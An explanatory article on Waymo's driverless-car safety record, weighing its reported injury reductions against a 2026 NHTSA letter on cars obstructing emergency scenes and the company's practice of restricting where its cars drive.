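Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 77 reported injuries in that distance. A cut of 82 per cent would leave about 14, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. Serious injuries are rarer, so the 95 per cent figure for them is based on fewer events.

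The choice of benchmark affects the comparison more than chance does. City streets differ from the national average, and Waymo's cars long avoided freeways. Waymo also has to report every minor crash, while human drivers leave some unreported, which would make the company look worse than it is. But Waymo chose the benchmark itself, and an average over mostly ordinary streets is weak evidence about freeways, which its passengers could use only from November 2025.

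An outside analysis supports part of the claim. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars. The analysis doesn't compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the data show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, but says they often can't understand context.

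The federal regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to the developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, described a "clear pattern" of cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called this a functional insufficiency and added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". The agency wanted to meet the companies by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

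The letter named no company. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* argues that the details point to Waymo, which has the largest American fleet. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) notes that local media in Dallas had reported in late May that a Waymo partly blocked fire trucks' route to a burning apartment building. Human drivers who obstruct emergency responders can be fined or even jailed, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) points out that it is unclear how the agency would penalize a company for doing the same.

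Morrison and Waymo can both be right. If one mile in 10,000 passes an emergency scene and the cars obstruct one scene in a hundred, they would obstruct a scene once every million miles. At two million miles a week, they would pass 200 scenes and obstruct two, which is enough for fire chiefs to see a pattern within a month or two. A passenger who takes a five-mile ride every day would wait more than 500 years, on average, to be in a car that obstructs a scene.

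Crash statistics would include hardly any of these failures. If a patient dies because a taxi blocked the street and delayed the ambulance, no crash is recorded. This kind of harm may be specific to driverless cars. Its size is uncertain, but the same invented rates allow a rough comparison. Over 100 million miles, an 82 per cent cut from 77 injuries would prevent 63, while the cars would obstruct 100 emergency scenes. The obstructions would cancel the benefit only if each did, on average, about two thirds as much harm as an injury crash. A delay of a few seconds does far less harm than that, though a delay of forty minutes could do far more.

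The two approaches also differ on the crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, near an elementary school at drop-off time, and a Waymo hit her. She had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). The car was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. In the company's statistics, this is one minor injury in many millions of miles. Federal investigators are asking whether a car should have been going even that fast past double-parked vehicles, with other children and a crossing guard close by. A low average injury rate doesn't answer that question, because the average would barely change even if the car was going too fast.

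### The price of a smaller domain

Several times, Waymo responded first by restricting where or when its cars drove. It shut down the service during the power failure, kept cars off fast roads that might flood, and limited freeway driving in April, May and November. Such restrictions are quick to apply because changing a map needs no new software. Being able to impose them is the main advantage an operator has over a company that sells cars to the public.

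Restricting where the cars drive works only when the company can tell in advance where the trouble will be. Weather forecasts and maps indicate which roads may flood, and freeways are easy to distinguish from streets. But officers may direct traffic at any junction after a crash, and school buses stop on ordinary residential roads, so Waymo had to change how its cars behaved in those two situations.

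Narrowing the domain also takes away rides. Waymo still gave more than half a million rides a week on surface streets in November 2026, but Engadget expects that losing freeways in California could change its routes, ride lengths and costs compared with Uber or Lyft. Koopman told The New York Times that the largest loss is likely to be airport trips, which account for much of the value the company could gain. He said that San Francisco's airport can be reached on surface streets, but that the trip is not very enjoyable.
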